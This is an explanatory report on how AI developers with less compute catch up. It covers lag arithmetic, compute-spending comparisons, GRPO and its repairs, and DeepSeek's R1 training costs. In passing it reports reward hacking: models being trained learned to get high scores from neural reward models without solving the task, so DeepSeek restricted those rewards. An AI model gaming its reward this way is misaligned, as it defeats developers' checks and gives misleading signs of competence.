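# How AI developers with less compute catch up through distillation and published reinforcement-learning methods

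## What lead does a compute advantage predict, and why might it be smaller?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one short piece, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and people in the field use "compute" to mean that arithmetic and the chips and money behind it. Over the past decade, developers who used more compute have generally built better models. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now have far more compute than most of their competitors.

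Some of those competitors still stay close. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu AI release models that match the best public American models from some months earlier. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. A company in this position does not have to discover everything itself, because it can use training methods that others have published and train its own model on text that a stronger model wrote, which people loosely call distillation.

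To judge how much distillation and published reinforcement-learning methods help a developer with less compute, we first need to know how far behind it should expect to be without them. The leader is the developer with the strongest model at a given time, and a follower is a developer trying to reach that level later. The lag is the number of months between the leader's model reaching a score and the follower's model matching it.

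### What compute buys at each stage

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. The usual measure is the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

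With more pretraining compute, a developer can train a bigger model, use more text, or both, which lowers the loss. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount, so the ratio between two developers' compute budgets is more informative than the difference.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses. This works much like pretraining but uses far less text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a well-known case in which DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens. Developers at this stage are therefore limited mainly by the supply of good examples rather than by compute.

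In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and also teaches them to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Much of the compute goes to generating the attempts, which chips do less efficiently than pretraining. SFT and RL together make up post-training.

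Post-training can greatly improve a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL. Those scores fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 22-point gap between the two models equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

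*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. If so, those gains came mostly from the part of the work that outsiders can most easily imitate. It is harder to say how much compute they took, because companies publish too little about post-training to establish a trend.

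Developers also devote only a small part of their research and development compute spending to training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of this spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A compute advantage therefore mostly lets a developer run more experiments and other research, and only in small part lets it train a bigger model.

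### From a ratio to a number of months

We can convert the ratio between two developers' compute into a time lag if we know how fast the leader's effective compute is growing. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. For example, a method that needs only a third of the compute to reach the same capability has the same effect as tripling training compute.

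Suppose the leader's effective compute is C today and grows by a factor G every year, so that after t years it is C × G^t. A follower has R times less compute but uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate. Its effective compute after t years is C × G^t / R. The leader had exactly that much some time earlier, L years ago, when

C × G^(t − L) = C × G^t / R.

Cancelling leaves G^L = R. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

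lag in months = 12 × log(R) / log(G).

The logarithms can be in any base. If R = 10 and G = 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 12 months behind, because the leader had a tenth of its present effective compute a year ago. A hundredfold disadvantage would only double the lag, to 24 months.

G = 10 is illustrative, and Epoch AI's current estimates suggest a higher value. According to its *Trends in AI* page, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its best guess for the gain from better methods, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two growth rates gives a G of 50, with a range from 10 to 250, so the illustrative value is at the slow end. The table gives the lag in months for three values of G and three compute ratios.

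| Yearly growth: compute × methods | G | R = 7 | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 × 50 | 250 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The least reliable part of the prediction is the estimated rate at which methods improve. Researchers usually estimate this rate by collecting past models, guessing any undisclosed training compute, and fitting a trend. One of the estimates that Epoch AI draws on assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any moment, which one of its co-authors now calls clearly false. A critic has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

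Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That range comes from the most compute-efficient models of each date. Some of them may be efficient because of copying, in which case using 60 in the formula would include the effect of copying in a baseline that is supposed to exclude it.

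G also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The exact factor is uncertain because OpenAI's held-out text is a small sample of its own code. But if the frontier has sped up this much, the same compute ratio now predicts fewer months of lag, with more progress in each month. A follower could be three months behind in both 2024 and 2026 and still have fallen further behind in ability.

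Two of the formula's assumptions shorten the predicted lag. The first is that the compute ratio stays constant. In an older Epoch AI analysis, with data to January 2025, the training compute of leading Chinese language models grew 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At those rates, a ratio of 10 becomes about 17 within a year. The second is that the follower gets the leader's methods as soon as the leader has them. If they arrived six months late, with R = 10 and methods improving tenfold a year, the predicted lag would rise from 7.1 months to 10.6. The baseline therefore already assumes that the follower learns a good deal from the leader, and a follower that had to discover everything alone would be further behind than the table shows.

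### Is the gap really tenfold?

The best evidence for R = 10 comes from company accounts. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that the gap was even wider for OpenAI. The two Chinese companies had to publish detailed finances because they had just listed in Hong Kong. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

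According to Epoch AI's spending breakdown, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million and $38 million in nine months, and Zhipu AI spent $183 million and $9 million in six months. If the Chinese companies' figures are scaled up to a full year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as the two combined. For research compute alone, the ratio is about 7, because Anthropic spends a larger share on serving customers, which does not directly improve its next model.

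MiniMax and Zhipu AI are separate companies and do not pool their chips, so combining their spending understates each one's disadvantage. On the same full-year basis, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much on compute as Zhipu AI and about 28 times as much as MiniMax. For research compute alone, the ratios are about 11 and 22. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since the companies pay different prices for different chips. These comparisons cover only followers whose accounts are public, and larger Chinese developers such as Alibaba may well be closer to the leaders.

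Single models provide a second piece of evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 followed, is ten times as many, though it calls that guess speculative. Ten is therefore a fair round number for R, but it is somewhat low for some individual followers.

### A lag shorter than predicted

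*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that several flagship open-weight models came out roughly two to six months behind the public frontier, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months. These lags are much shorter than the illustrative twelve months but only modestly shorter than the seven months that Epoch AI's central estimates imply. At the fast end of the range, the discrepancy nearly disappears for R = 10, though it grows again for a company like MiniMax, with a ratio above 20. Any claim that followers are "too close" for their compute therefore depends on a value of G, even if that value is unstated. Leaders may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lags are longer than the measured ones.

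Published methods and copied outputs are the two ways a follower could, without much more compute, lag the leader by less than predicted. Either one shortens the lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a method triples the effective compute of both, the leader's advantage is unchanged. As Epoch AI puts it, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". If the method triples only the follower's effective compute, the gap shrinks from ten-fold to about 3.3-fold.

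Copied outputs meet this condition almost by definition. The leader has no stronger model to imitate, while the follower gets training data that took someone else years and billions of dollars to make possible. Much of the progress also seems to have come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the public training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Their work was at a scale hundreds of thousands of times smaller than R1's training and covered only pretraining, so the proportions may not hold at the frontier. Still, good data is probably worth more to a follower than a good training recipe.

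It is less clear that published methods help followers catch up, because leaders can use them too. Epoch AI doubts that they favour followers much, since the big companies keep up with the academic literature and researchers change jobs in both directions. Some innovations even help the leader more, because their benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold compared with the older LSTM in small training runs, and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger.

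If about nine-tenths of a leader's research compute goes on something other than the final run, a follower who knows in advance which ideas work could skip much of that, which might shrink the leader's advantage. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, and checked whether they do. MiniMax does, at 22.6%, although the figure falls to about 12% without its video models. Zhipu AI does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question, but both followers evidently still run a lot of their own experiments.

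A published method also helps followers more than the leader if the leader already had it. When a follower publishes something that OpenAI or Anthropic worked out privately a year earlier, only the other followers gain from it. GRPO, the RL method that DeepSeek published, may be an example, depending on what the method does and how much of a working RL system it leaves out.

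## How does GRPO work, and how much of the RL recipe is public?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale RL, and that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more RL compute and with more time spent reasoning about each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Other developers now knew that the approach worked and roughly how much it could improve a model.

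OpenAI named no algorithm when it announced o1, and it did not describe the training questions or how it scored the answers. It also kept o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. The commercial motive makes sense because a rival could have trained on the full reasoning.

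But a usable algorithm was already public. Seven months earlier, DeepSeek's paper on a small mathematics model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), had introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company later used to train R1.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO has the model being trained, called the policy, write N answers to the same question. The answers differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. A scorer then gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. In the simplest case, the question has a known answer, and the reward is 1 if the final result matches it and 0 otherwise.

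The reward alone is a poor guide to what the policy should change. If the policy nearly always solves a question, one more correct answer carries little information, while a correct answer to a question it usually gets wrong is worth reinforcing. GRPO therefore compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

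Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer.

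If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right, but then the policy has little left to learn from the question. The first case is a limitation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that RL cannot improve a policy that never samples a correct answer, because it has no reward signal.

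Larger groups help, up to a point. If the policy solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a success less than 2% of the time. RL of this kind therefore improves a model mostly on questions it can already solve occasionally, so the quality of the starting model matters a great deal. Developers sometimes use a cold start, first fine-tuning the model on example reasoning so that it solves enough problems for RL to work.

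Once it has the advantages, GRPO adjusts the policy's parameters to raise this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ } ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- θ stands for the policy's parameters, and E for the average over training questions and over the answers that the policy samples.
- oᵢ is answer i, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t counts its tokens.
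- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the policy now assigns to token t of answer i, divided by the probability it assigned when it wrote the answer.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) leaves ρ alone if it lies between the two limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. A common value of ε is 0.2.
- KLᵢₜ estimates how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If q is the reference copy's probability for the token divided by the policy's, then KLᵢₜ = q − log q − 1. This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

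At the first update every ρ equals 1. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, making its tokens more probable raises J. Once a token is 1.2 times as probable as before, clipping stops J from rising, and the token gets no further push. For a wrong answer, the downward push stops when the token's probability falls to 0.8 of its old value. Clipping matters because developers usually take several update steps on one batch of answers. In training R1, for example, DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 parts and updated the model after each part, so it had already changed the model 15 times before using the last part.

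### What GRPO saves

Most developers had previously used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has the same clipped ratio but estimates the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward the answer will get. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so the developer has to store and train two big models. GRPO replaces the value model's predictions with the group's average reward.

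*DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later revised and expanded) explains that the value model is also hard to train, because the score arrives only at the end of an answer, and in a long reasoning trace the model may go back and contradict what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek's researchers compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default, but came close after careful tuning. So GRPO mainly saves memory, compute and tuning effort, and there is little sign that it produces a better model than well-tuned PPO.

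GRPO also has drawbacks. It needs many answers to each question, and generating them takes a lot of compute. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, GRPO reinforces mistaken steps in a solution that happens to end correctly and discourages good steps in one that fails.

GRPO's idea of comparing each answer with its group's average was not entirely new. Liu and colleagues note that it is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which goes back to a 2019 paper. A well-staffed laboratory could have developed something similar without DeepSeek, so leading developers probably learned little from GRPO's publication. Smaller developers gained a simple recipe that a major company had tested.

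GRPO's first results were modest. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025, improved far more with the same update rule, but almost everything else in the training setup had changed.

| | DeepSeekMath's RL model | R1-Zero |
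|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on worked solutions | 671 billion parameters, straight from pretraining |
| Source of the reward | Another neural network | Fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Weight of the KL penalty, β | 0.04 | 0.001 |

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

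DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between labels. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. A program compared the model's math results with the known answers and ran its contest programs against test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because the model being trained tends to find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

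Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer throughout training and increasingly included self-checks and alternative approaches. The word "wait" was rare at first but became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers took this as evidence that RL alone can produce sophisticated reasoning.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because DeepSeek-V3-Base showed signs of self-reflection before any RL. When Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics problems, it wrote things like "wait" and "verify the problem". RL made such behaviour more common, but more self-reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. DeepSeek also acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though it says it did not add such text on purpose.

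To check whether RL works without that exposure, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. The resulting model clearly beat both GPT-4o and the standard fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. This supports the claim that RL can draw out reasoning without examples from a reasoning model, although Qwen2-Math-7B had already learned a great deal of mathematics.

In other experiments, success depended on the choice of base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, and it saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Yet Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suspect that its developers had pretrained it on questions joined to their answers, so that it was already partly fine-tuned. A follower that adopts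 GRPO therefore still needs a good base model, which it can download.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it handled ordinary requests poorly. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and built R1 in four stages, saving intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

R1's training began with a cold start, which fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning to produce Dev1. R1-Zero generated the solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and legible ones. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rest with those rewrites as examples, and people checked the output. The cold start was mainly meant to make the reasoning pleasant to read, since R1-Zero had shown that the base model could learn without one.

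DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with GRPO, adding a reward for staying in the language of the question, to produce Dev2. Next it had Dev2 answer a large set of questions several times each and threw away the wrong and unreadable answers. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. According to the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning the original base model on these examples, rather than continuing from Dev2. Dev3 thus learned from Dev2's written answers, which makes this stage a form of distillation within one company. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on the same 800,000 examples.

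A final 1,700-step round of RL on Dev3 produced R1. Rules scored the reasoning tasks. DeepSeek added neural reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because training against them for longer led to reward hacking.

The table gives DeepSeek's scores for each version and the figures DeepSeek quotes for o1. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site with chess-style ratings. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AlpacaEval measures how often another model picks its responses as better.

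| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 2061 |
| IF-Eval, % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | – |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL then recovered most of the lost AIME score, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA. The later stages therefore served mainly to turn a strong problem-solver into a usable assistant. R1 roughly matched o1 on AIME and Codeforces but scored below it on GPQA. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set, so its development choices probably favoured that benchmark.

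### Repairs to GRPO

Other developers soon found that they could not reproduce DeepSeek's results with the published equation. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model from Alibaba. They got 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for RL on the same model. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had trained on programming and science questions as well as mathematics. But the gap is large, and the researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

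They then added fixes one at a time, two of which dealt with answers that hit the length limit. Their program had been marking these answers as failures, which penalized sound reasoning for being long. Ignoring the cut-off answers raised the score to 36%. Later they added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit, which raised the score from 38% to 41%.

Another fix loosened the clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit of 1.08 is above 1. Training therefore easily reinforced the policy's existing habits but did little to strengthen unusual choices, and the policy's answers to a question became nearly identical. DAPO raised only the upper limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, and gained two points. The revised R1 paper gives ε as 10 for R1's first RL stage, which nearly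 removes the clip. DeepSeek warns that a low value cuts off the signal from many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

One of the other two fixes was to count every token equally, rather than every answer, which added one point. The other was to discard questions for which the policy's answers were all correct or all wrong. Such questions contribute nothing, as in the worked example, and they take up a growing share of each batch as the policy improves. DAPO keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with questions that have mixed results. This raised the score from 42% to 50%, the biggest single gain, though the size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the fixes. Discarding the questions that the policy always fails does not teach it to solve them.

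Liu and colleagues identified a related fault. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer one is penalized a tenth as much, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or hardly ever solves. With eight answers per question, a question with one success counts about 1.5 times as much as a question with four.

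Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In their tests, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers considerably shorter, which saves compute. This result also weakens the popular view that R1-Zero's answers grew longer because it was thinking more deeply, since the formula may have caused some of that growth. They found the same length bias in five widely available implementations of PPO, so the bias may also explain the longer answers that researchers had seen under PPO.

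GRPO has a more serious problem with larger models. R1 and many other recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO can make such models collapse during training, often beyond repair. Restarting from an earlier saved copy with different settings did not help.

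They trace the collapse to the ratio ρ, which is meant to correct for an older version of the policy having written the answers. The correction is valid on average over many samples, but GRPO applies it separately at each token, where it has only one sample. This adds noise that builds up over long answers. In a wrong answer, the weight on a token also has no upper limit, so a token that has become three times as probable counts three times as much. Mixtures of experts make the problem worse. In their test model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, which made the token probabilities fluctuate.

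Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

sᵢ = (ρᵢ₁ × ρᵢ₂ × … × ρᵢₙ)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in answer i.

If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes three times as probable and the others stay the same, sᵢ is about 1.0001. GSPO clips or keeps the entire answer depending on whether sᵢ is within its limits, which can be as tight as 1.0004. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO learned faster than GRPO for the same compute. It did so without Routing Replay, a workaround that forces the model to reuse its earlier choice of experts. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models, which is better evidence that it works at scale than the test on one model.

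It is less certain that GSPO works for the reason its inventors give. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the correcting weights from a close copy of GSPO and kept only the clipping of whole answers. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. The paper describes the test as preliminary, but the result suggests that GSPO is stable because it leaves out answers on which the policy has already moved too far.

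*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces SAPO, which replaces the clip's sudden cut-off with a weight that shrinks smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. SAPO still works token by token, so a few extreme tokens can destabilize a whole training run. GSPO, by contrast, treats a long reasoning trace as one unit, so it cannot distinguish between the trace's parts, according to *HISPO* (2026). *ARLArena* (2026) compares several of these methods on agents, models that use tools over many turns, and identifies clipping whole answers as a key factor in keeping their training stable.

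None of these has clearly replaced GRPO. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), developers of reasoning models still use it widely, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents. Some researchers now combine it with distillation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) covers hybrids that add a signal from a teacher model to the GRPO update. Published work may not reflect the methods the leading companies use, since they seldom disclose them.

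### What the reports leave out

Developers trying to catch up can now read the GRPO equation, several tested fixes and the settings that DeepSeek used. The DAPO team also released its training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics questions. In its conclusions about R1, however, DeepSeek says the key to unlocking a base model's reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute. It does not list the update rule, and developers share the three things it does list the least.

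In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) could say only that R1-Zero's training data came from "unknown sources". The revised R1 paper describes the training questions in much more detail. It reports 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, and gives examples of the fine-tuning data. But it has only the letters "xxx" where the address for downloading the data should be.

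The figures for R1-Zero's training data are also hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, more than twice the 88,000 that the paper lists for reasoning. Either R1-Zero trained on questions missing from the list, or one of the figures doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

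The R1 paper writes the probability ratio for a whole answer and does not divide by length, whereas *DeepSeekMath* writes it for each token and does divide. But the R1 paper's remarks about clipping refer to tokens, so readers cannot tell which version DeepSeek's program computed, or whether R1-Zero had the length bias that Liu and colleagues describe. The training code would settle this, but DeepSeek describes releasing only the models' weights and the code for running them.

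Checking answers can be difficult. In mathematics, a program has to recognise when two differently written expressions are equal. DAPO avoided this problem by using a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily judge whether they were correct.

Checking a solution to a programming contest problem requires test cases, which the contest sites keep private. For 7,655 such problems that it used to prepare R1's data, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate tests. It discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept the ones that caught known wrong solutions. Another developer can copy this procedure from the paper but has to build the tests again.

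The paper offers much less for other kinds of work. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, only 7.2 points above DeepSeek-V3. Much of the work developers now want models to do is of this kind, with long tasks that require tools. A follower that wants to train for it needs simulated workplaces and automatic checks, which the R1 recipe does not supply.

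Failed experiments are perhaps the least documented part of the RL recipe. DeepSeek describes two ideas it gave up. One was to reward each reasoning step separately, which failed partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether it is right. The other was to search through possible continuations, as game-playing programs do, which failed because language allows far too many. These accounts are useful because either idea could occupy a team for months.

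The two reported failures cover only part of the project, though. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes, DeepSeek places both in the early stages. Its paper gives no comparable account of abandoned runs at full scale, such as how many it started before the one that became R1-Zero or which settings made them collapse. Developers trying to catch up have to use their own compute to find this out.

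## How much does a published method save a follower?

A developer that wants its own reasoning model has to pay for three things: discovery, which is finding a method that works at all; adaptation, which is running experiments to make the method work on its own base model; and the final run, which trains the released model. Publication removes most of the cost of discovery. It also lowers the cost of adaptation, because a paper narrows the range of settings worth trying, but the follower still has to run its own experiments. The follower also pays for the entire final run, though a more efficient method makes that run cheaper for both leader and follower.

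Even an announcement without technical details can save a follower money. After OpenAI announced o1, other developers could commit chips to large-scale RL with much less risk. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, others realise they can too and put a lot of effort into it.

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. The true lag was probably longer, since OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before the announcement. DeepSeek had a head start, since it already had GRPO and was about to finish DeepSeek-V3 when OpenAI announced o1.

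Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is true, a company with plenty of compute benefited from the announcement even faster than DeepSeek did.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in 2025, gives the training cost. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per H800 chip. The last row gives the commonly cited figure for V3, converted to chip-hours at the same price.

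| | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath | about 2.8 million | $5.58 million |

Turning V3 into R1 therefore added about 5% to the cost of V3. The $294,000 covers only successful runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which leaves no room in the total for failed attempts. The total also excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

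Almost all of the tenfold difference in training compute that Epoch AI tentatively estimates between R1 and o1 comes from the base models. Epoch AI's guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little. R1's post-training was small too. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible for RL, its 147,000 chip-hours would amount to about 5 × 10^22 operations, or little more than 1% of the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for R1. R1 is often cited as proof that a follower can do the same work with a tenth of the compute, but the comparison mainly suggests that DeepSeek had an efficient base model. It shows almost nothing about how much compute DeepSeek saved by knowing that RL would work, because neither estimate includes the compute used to discover that.

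### What it cost others to repeat

*DAPO*, from a group outside DeepSeek, came out eight weeks after R1. Its repaired version of GRPO slightly beat the AIME score DeepSeek had reached with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in half as many training steps. Steps are an imperfect measure of compute here, because DAPO generates extra answers to fill each batch.

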